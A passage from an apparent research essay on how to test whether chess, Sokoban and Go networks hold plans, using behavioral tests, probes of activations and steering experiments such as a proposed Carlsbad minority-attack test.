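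Continuing towards a blocked target does not prove commitment either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, the model no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal steps led towards the key. A chess network might likewise keep attacking the c6 pawn because weak pawns are usually worth attacking, even when this one no longer is.

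### Descriptions that have to work against several replies

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) defines a complete strategy as a mapping from every position to a move, and a partial strategy as one that covers only some positions. A partial strategy can therefore specify how White should respond to each of several moves by Black.

This definition covers much more than plans. Any network that always plays its highest-rated move has a complete strategy, even if its weights are random. For a strategy to count as a plan, someone should be able to work out many of its moves from a short description of an aim. Cui and colleagues tested something close to this on 100 Lichess puzzles.

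For each puzzle, Cui and colleagues built a tree with Stockfish's best move at each of the solver's turns and up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns. A language model described the tree in words, and a language model then played the puzzle using the description. During play, they tried up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns and continued with the one the player handled worst. The score is the chance of winning from the final position, calculated from Stockfish's evaluation.

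| What the player received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Concept keywords | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| Description that o3 wrote from the keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| Description that o3 wrote from the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Best play by Stockfish, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Concept labels alone typically helped little, though the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did gain from them. It gained more from the descriptions that o3 wrote from the keywords, but part of that extra gain came from concrete moves that o3 had added.

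The label "minority attack" could have the same weakness. If it doesn't improve predictions, White may have no such plan, or the predicting model may not have learned what the label implies after each reply. Training that model on many labelled games would make the second explanation less likely.

Cui and colleagues also tested 30 students on puzzles from a book of chess tactics. When the test followed only the opponent's best reply, the students scored 0.604 with o3's descriptions and 0.573 with the book's solutions. When it followed three replies, they scored 0.513 with o3's descriptions and 0.531 with the book's solutions. These differences are small compared with the spread between players, but they suggest that a description can work better for the expected line than for the alternatives. A test of a long plan should therefore cover several replies.

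The puzzle results do not extend to long plans. A three-ply puzzle contains two moves by the solver and one reply. In a 19-ply stretch, the opponent replies nine times, and three options each time give 19,683 lines. Even with enough computing power, the score would be unsuitable. Cui and colleagues chose puzzles because good and bad moves lead to very different positions. In a Carlsbad position, however, White could ignore a description of the minority attack, play e4 instead and score equally well. The score would have to measure whether White pursued the described aim.

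### Can best moves look planned when no plan exists?

The main objection to behavioral evidence is that a string of individually best moves can look planned even when no plan exists. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* labels a position "long-term planning" when its network finds grandmaster Nigel Short's famous king walk there. The walk is part of a plan when a person explains it that way, but the network may have found each step separately. Ciancarini and Pareschi do not count strong moves alone as evidence of planning.

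The transformers Ruoss and colleagues built in 2024 are the best-known case of strong play without explicit search. Their largest training set contained 15.3 billion examples, each pairing a position and a move with Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after that move. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million games and shuffled them, so the network never trained on a game as a sequence. To play, the program estimates the result of every legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate.

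The largest of these networks reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also played the entire solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it solved even the longer puzzles by choosing each move separately. Networks without search have since become stronger. *Chessformer* reports a rating of 2466 for its best one, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network on the same scale.

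These results show that coherent play doesn't require a stored plan or explicit search, but the network may still have a plan in a weaker sense. A quiet move like Rab1 achieves little unless b4 follows, so an accurate estimate of its value depends on what White will do next. Choosing the best move and following a plan may therefore be two descriptions of the same behavior. Stockfish also produced its estimates by searching, and the transformer may have learned to calculate something about the continuation to reproduce them.

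However, Stockfish's estimate assumes strong play afterwards, and the network may not play that well. It could choose Rab1 because b4 would be a good follow-up, then not play b4. Ruoss and colleagues' program had this problem in winning positions, where it could start one checkmate and then switch to another.

A researcher could check whether the network follows up moves that are best only if a particular later move is played. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Rab1 gives White an expected result of 0.56, but only 0.51 if White may not play b4 in the next ten plies, while h3 gives 0.54 in both cases. Rab1 is then better than h3 only if White will follow it with b4. If the network often plays moves like Rab1 and then omits the follow-up, its moves do not form a consistent sequence, even if each one looks strong.

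Another check is to offer the player pairs of equally strong moves in which only one move serves the aim. With six such choices per game, a player choosing at random would pick the move that serves the aim all six times in one game out of 64. A player with a fixed preference for queenside moves would also pick it every time, so the researcher should test positions where White has prepared e4 as well. In those positions, a player with a consistent aim should favor the moves that support e4.

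Sufficiently fine estimates, made afresh at every move, would also produce all of this behavior, so studying more games cannot rule out that explanation. Finding out whether those estimates depend on a signal for the aim requires examining the network's activations.

### What behavior can rule out

Behavior can count strongly against a particular aim. If the label "minority attack" does not improve predictions over hundreds of games, and White chooses at random between b4 and e4 even after preparing b4, then the minority attack does not guide White's play. This holds even if a probe can read b5 from the activations, since a network can represent a line without adopting it. But White could still have an aim that the researcher did not list. Poor play can also hide an aim because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability.

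No sequence of moves can confirm that the activations contain a plan. A table listing the network's move probabilities for every possible input would behave exactly like the network in every test above, yet it would contain no signal for b5 that someone could locate or change. Nobody could build a table that large, and a real network has to compute its moves somehow, so consistent play is a good reason to look for such a signal. But consistent play does not show whether the network represents b5, weak pawns in general or only the value of the next move.

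*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well an agent's actions in new situations can be predicted from behavioral data alone, even on the assumption that an internal model of the world guides the agent. A network that pursued b5 in every Carlsbad test might still do something else in an unfamiliar structure.

Arghal and colleagues therefore combined their behavioral tests with probes of the language model's activations. Before the model reasoned about its next step, the activations held more information about later steps of the route. Afterwards, the information in them was more concentrated on the next step, a change that the model's path through the grid could not have revealed.

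## Changing a plan inside the network and watching the play that follows

To find out whether a plan signal guides a network's moves, a researcher has to change the signal and see whether the moves then follow a different plan. The best existing example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

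### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent with a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. The agent is model-free, meaning it was given no separate model for predicting the effects of its actions. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels.

They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. For an agent to count as planning, it must:

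1. form plans,
2. evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and
3. be influenced by them when it acts.

A network could meet only some of these conditions. In Leela's "forgotten" puzzles, the network represents a winning line and then plays something else, so the third condition needs its own test.

### Labels that leave the timing open

Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 grid. Bush and colleagues suspected that the agent uses them to keep a map of what will happen on each square. They gave every square two labels:

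- **Agent approach direction:** the direction of the agent's next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction of the next push that moves a box off the square.

Each label is up, down, left, right or "never", which means the event does not happen again before the level ends. The labels come from what the agent goes on to do, so they describe its behavior and not just the board.

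Neither label depends on when the event happens. If a box will move right off a square, the label is "right" whether that takes two steps or 40. A probe for the b5 advance also needs a label that doesn't depend on timing, because White may play b5 at ply 5 or at ply 13.

Bush and colleagues also tried labels with fixed timing, such as the agent's action four steps from now. Probes for these labels took a layer's entire state as input and had 10,240 parameters, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The probes for the two map labels did much better, even though they had 160 parameters and used only a single square's 32 numbers. If they had tested only the fixed-timing labels, Bush and colleagues might have concluded that the agent had no plan.

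The F1 scores for agent approach direction, averaged over the five possible labels, show how much the activations add:

| What the probe sees | Agent's third layer | Raw board |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| A 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The raw-board probes in this table take only the same square or patch as input, so part of the gap comes from information the network has moved there from elsewhere on the board. A stricter baseline would use the whole board, as the matched Carlsbad test does.

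### Plans that improve while the board stands still

The agent's network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each action. Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks per level. Over these ticks, the probes became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

This result helps separate a plan from the position. The board did not change during the 15 ticks, so the improvement had to come from the agent's own computation. A memoryless chess network can't show this effect between moves. The closest equivalent is a plan that becomes clearer from one layer to the next.

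Extra time also improved the agent's play. In one set of levels, an obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent still needs. Without extra time, the agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2. To solve at least half of the levels with longer corridors, it needed one extra step for length 4, two for length 10 and three for length 14. A search that moves along the corridor would produce this pattern.

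The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct. In several examples, the decoded map first shows a short route that would fail, then changes to a longer one that would work. Bush and colleagues call this evidence qualitative, and the examples come from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see.

### Making the agent take the longer route

For the third condition, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the agent itself had to choose a route, and in the other half it had to choose a route for a box. Left alone, the agent took the short route. To change this, they added the probe's weights w for a chosen label to the activations g on a chosen square:

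g′ = g + w

They added the vector for "never" on squares along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. A test counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
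|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the map influences the agent's behavior over many steps. The probe vectors worked better than the random ones in every layer, though the margin was smallest for box routes in layer 1.

The random vectors did surprisingly well, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make it less attractive. Their success also varied greatly across the five random sets Bush and colleagues used, with a standard deviation of 14 to 38 percentage points in most columns. A chess version should use many more sets.

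Leaving out the "never" vectors lowered the success rate, especially for the agent's own route. Much of the effect therefore came from discouraging the short route rather than encouraging the long one. Similarly, a chess network might turn to b5 only because the researcher suppressed e4.

Damage to the network could explain why an agent takes a worse route, but it can't easily explain better play, so Bush and colleagues also tested 200 corridor levels that the agent couldn't solve without extra time. When they added vectors for the right direction at the corridor entrance, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

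### Channels that store paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism behind such maps in another agent with the same design, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent's three layers have 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers identified 59 of these as "path channels". For example, if a channel for pushing boxes down is strongly active on a square, the agent will push a box down from there.

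They checked this by erasing the state that channels carried over from the previous step while letting them recompute from the current observation. Erasing this state in the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 random path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

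The network builds a path with small sets of weights called kernels, which pass activation from a square to its neighbors:

1. Some kernels start a path next to a box or a target.
2. Others extend it one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. A wall produces negative activation, which travels back along the path and erases it.
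4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The third step supports the claim that the agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues collected cases in which a path faded next to a square with negative activation. When they made that activation positive, the path survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones.

Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. The agent needs both when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and then the information moves to a short-term channel. A chess network might likewise represent "b5 now" and "b5 eventually" separately, and a vector for one might not work for the other. In that case, the probes for future moves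 in Leela would mostly find "b5 now".

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed activations directly to make the agent choose a different action. For box movements, this worked in 86.3% of cases with the box channels and 82.5% with a probe's vector. For the agent's own movements, the corresponding figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. These scores cover only the next action, so the long-route experiment is still the better model for testing a plan.

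They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more agents they trained separately. But they can't yet explain what determines when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the agent's plan.

### What does not carry over from Sokoban

Sokoban has no opponent, so once the agent has a workable route, only its own mistakes can stop it from following it. White's route to b5 also depends on Black's moves, so we can only assign a probability to "a pawn will reach b5".

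The targets in Sokoban are part of the input and never move, so the agent only has to find a way to them. In a Carlsbad position the network has to choose whether to target c6, the center or the king, and the weak pawn on c6 may not exist until the attack has succeeded. The target is even less definite in Go, where a framework has no fixed boundary.

Sokoban's rules are also local. An agent or box moves one square at a time, so a kernel that extends a path by one square matches the rules well. A chess plan is rarely a path, and it isn't obvious which squares should hold the signal for a minority attack.

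The last difference is recurrence, which lets the Sokoban agent store a route in its state and use it on the next step. Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent without recurrence and could steer it with the same kind of intervention after making the vectors four times as large. This evidence, which they describe as preliminary, suggests that such a test can work on a network without memory.

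### The closest experiments in chess

No published experiment appears to have changed a plan signal inside a chess or Go network and then scored which plan the next several moves carried out. The experiments that patched Leela and those that steered AlphaZero with concept vectors measured which move the network chose or whether it solved a puzzle.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) steered a network through whole games. The network had learned chess from written game records, and Karvonen added a vector for player skill at every character of the record. In 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, adding the vector raised the network's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. When the games began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.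 This shows that steering can work over a full game, but the experiment changed the network's skill rather than a plan.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) steered Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They used positions where it blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. At the lowest ratings, strengthening features for relevant chess concepts raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while random steering raised it only to 16.3%. Probes for chess concepts remained about as accurate as before, so the steering had not disrupted the network's other information about the board. The experiment scored single moves, not the play that followed.

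The intervention that looks most like a plan is a written prompt rather than a change to the network's activations. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess network to follow written descriptions of a playing style. The prompt "castle queenside and storm the enemy king with your pawns" raised the share of games with queenside castling from 13% to 94%. The network had learned to follow such prompts from labelled games, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary network has a plan of its own. Castling is also a single move, and many different plans can follow it.

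### A plan intervention for the Carlsbad structure

The Sokoban design could work for the choice between the minority attack and the central break, starting with the version of Leela that sees only the current board:

1. **Choose the positions.** Take 200 Carlsbad positions in which a strong engine rates b5 and e4 about equally and the network, playing without search, sometimes goes for each. The breaks should usually come after the seventh ply.
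2. **Find a direction for each plan.** In other Carlsbad positions, average the activations where the network goes on to play b5, where it goes on to play e4, and where it does neither. Subtract the "neither" average from each of the other two.
3. **Steer or patch.** Add one of the two directions to the activations when White is to move, or replace some activations with those from a position where the network follows the other plan.
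4. **Play on.** Let the network play White for 20 plies against an unchanged copy of itself with fixed settings.
5. **Score the games.** Have someone who does not know which games involved an intervention label each one "minority attack", "central break" or "neither", using rules written in advance.

Step 2 needs the "neither" group because two groups would give only one direction and its opposite. Pushing the network towards b5 would then be the same as pushing it away from e4, so the researcher could not tell the two effects apart.

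The positions in step 2 should also have the same most likely next move, for example h3. Otherwise, the minority-attack direction might just be a direction for playing b4 immediately.

Steering suits this test better than patching. After a few moves, the position that supplied the replacement activations no longer matches the game, so the researcher would have to find a new one for each move. Along with the plan, a patch also carries over every other difference between the two positions.

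The researcher has to decide how strongly to steer. The natural size is the average difference between the groups in step 2. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From? (2026)* similarly tests whether a steering direction in a language model still works at the size of a naturally occurring change. The experiment that recovered Leela's forgotten puzzles worked best with a large push, half the average size of the layer's entire activations. To guard against a lucky choice of strength, Sandmann and colleagues chose it on half of their puzzles and tested it on the other half, and the Carlsbad test should do the same.

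The computing should be manageable. Badanin reports playing 12,000 full games in ten minutes on one machine with four graphics processors. Playing 20 games from each of the 200 positions under 53 conditions (no change, the two plan directions and 50 random directions) would make 212,000 games, which would take about three hours at Badanin's speed.

### Controls for damage and general effects

In a successful test, each direction would make its own plan more common and leave everything else about the same. The numbers below are invented.

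| Change to the network | Minority attack | Central break | Neither | White's average result | Unrelated tactics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.55 | 90% |
| Random directions | 31% | 46% | 23% | 0.54 | 89% |
| Minority-attack direction | 68% | 14% | 18% | 0.54 | 89% |
| Central-break direction | 9% | 74% | 17% | 0.55 | 90% |

Random directions of equal size show how much any disturbance changes the play. Sandmann and colleagues used 50 of them. If the minority-attack direction were no different from a random one, it would have a one in 51 chance, or about 2%, of raising the share of minority attacks more than all 50 did.

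Purely random directions may be too weak a comparison, because the network may never produce anything like them. The researcher could also shuffle the labels in step 2, compute directions from the shuffled groups and scale them to the same size. These directions would resemble ordinary differences between Carlsbad positions but have no connection to a plan.

The next control is playing strength. Because the engine rates the two plans equally, switching between them should barely affect White's results. If White's average result fell from 0.55 to 0.40, the network might be playing b5 because it could no longer detect the move's flaws. Badanin found a similar ambiguity with a prompt to attack the king at all costs. The network lost more games with the prompt, but it could have been attacking as instructed or just playing badly.

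For a more specific check, the researcher adds the same direction in tactical puzzles unrelated to the queenside, such as forks, pins or checkmates. If the network solves far fewer of them, adding the direction has damaged more than the choice of plan. If it solves more, the direction may be a general signal for better play. Probes for other concepts, like those that Jiao and colleagues used, can reveal damage that doesn't show up in the moves.

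The "neither" column helps show whether a direction makes the network pursue one plan more often or only stops it from pursuing the other. If the minority-attack direction had cut central breaks from 50% to 14% but raised "neither" from 20% to 56%, it would only have stopped the network from playing e4.

### Steering once and steering on every move

Suppose the researcher steers the network on White's first move only. Nothing inside a memoryless network records that anyone changed its activations, so the change can affect later play only through the first move. In symbols,

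P(plan) = Σ π′(a) × G(a)

The sum runs over White's possible first moves. π′(a) is the probability that the steered network plays move a, and G(a) is the probability that the plan follows if the unchanged network continues after a.

Take the earlier invented position in which the minority attack follows in 90% of games after Rab1 and 10% after f3, so that it appears in 50% of games when White plays each move half the time. If steering raises the probability of Rab1 to 80%, the minority attack appears in

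0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of games. This looks like a lasting change of plan. But the researcher could get the same 74% without touching the activations, by simply making White play Rab1 in 80% of games. In another position, where the minority attack follows half the time after either move, steering the first move would have no effect on the plan, however good the direction was.

The formula also provides a check on the experiment. Among games that begin with Rab1, the minority attack must be equally common with and without steering, apart from chance variation. If it isn't, something else is carrying information between moves, such as a search tree the program has kept.

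History planes give the first move another way to influence later ones, though they do not change the formula. Leela's original network could use a recent Rab1 as evidence that b4 should follow.

Steering on every White move tests whether the direction can guide a whole series of moves. It can't show that the network keeps a plan, because the researcher adds the signal again each time. It can also produce what looks like a plan by making each move more likely separately. Suppose the minority attack needs three particular moves and the network plays each independently with a probability of 50%. All three then occur in 12.5% of games. If steering created a general preference for queenside moves that raised each probability to 80%, all three would occur in 51% of games.

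To rule out such a preference, the researcher can use positions in which the same aim requires different moves. Where b4 is safe, steering should make b4 more likely. Where a black pawn on a5 covers b4, it should make a3 more likely. After White has played b5 and exchanged on c6, it should favor moves that attack the c6 pawn. Steering with a direction for the minority attack should have all three effects, whereas steering with a direction for "play b4" would make White lose a pawn in the second position. The a3 case is the most informative, because White's next move there is not b4, the move most associated with the plan.

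| When the researcher steers | What can carry the effect to later moves | What a change of plan would show |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in a network that sees only the current board | The new board | The first move makes the plan more likely |
| Once, in a network with history planes | The new board and the record of recent boards | The same, or that the network follows up its recent moves |
| Once, in a recurrent network | The new board and the internal state | The network may have stored the plan |
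| On every move, in any network | The researcher's repeated change | The direction can guide a series of moves |

The Sokoban experiments fall into different rows. Bush and colleagues added the "never" vectors at every step, but added the direction vector only until the agent or box had used the square. The success rates therefore show that the map guides behavior, but not that the agent would have remembered the new route on its own.

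Taufeeque and colleagues made a one-time change in a single level. They wrote two unfinished routes for a box into the agent's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes stopped two squares short of the target, the agent completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one stopped two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The written routes influenced its choice, but one level is too little to show how long such a change usually lasts. A larger test could change the state once, make the agent stand still for several steps, and check whether the new route persists while the board stays the same.

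For a memoryless chess network, the most useful experiment would be to steer on every move in one set of games and only on the first move in another. If the minority attack appeared in 68% of games with repeated steering, 35% with one-time steering and 30% with none, the direction would guide the play, but the first move would do little to keep the plan going. If both kinds of steering gave 68%, the plan would depend mainly on the first move.

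### The same test in Go

Two equally good plans are easier to find in Go than in chess. Bush and colleagues turned each of their 25 designs into eight levels by rotating and reflecting it. A Go researcher could similarly choose an early position whose left and right halves mirror each other. Extending a framework on the left is then exactly as good as extending one on the right, so no engine has to compare them. Reflecting the "build on the right" direction would also give the "build on the left" direction, although the researcher should check both, since a trained network may not treat the two sides identically. Chess positions lack this symmetry because the king and queen start on different squares and castling differs on the two sides.

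KataGo's input includes recent moves, which would usually break the symmetry. The researcher could use KataGo's setting for ignoring them at the start, or test each position with its mirror image and average the results.

The score should count building moves, as in the pairs with equal predicted ownership, but in each region over the next 20 plies. Ladders and small life-and-death problems in a distant corner can serve as the unrelated tactics. Steering could also change KataGo's ownership prediction directly. If predicted ownership on the right rose but White made no more building moves there than it did without steering, steering would have changed the prediction without changing the plan.
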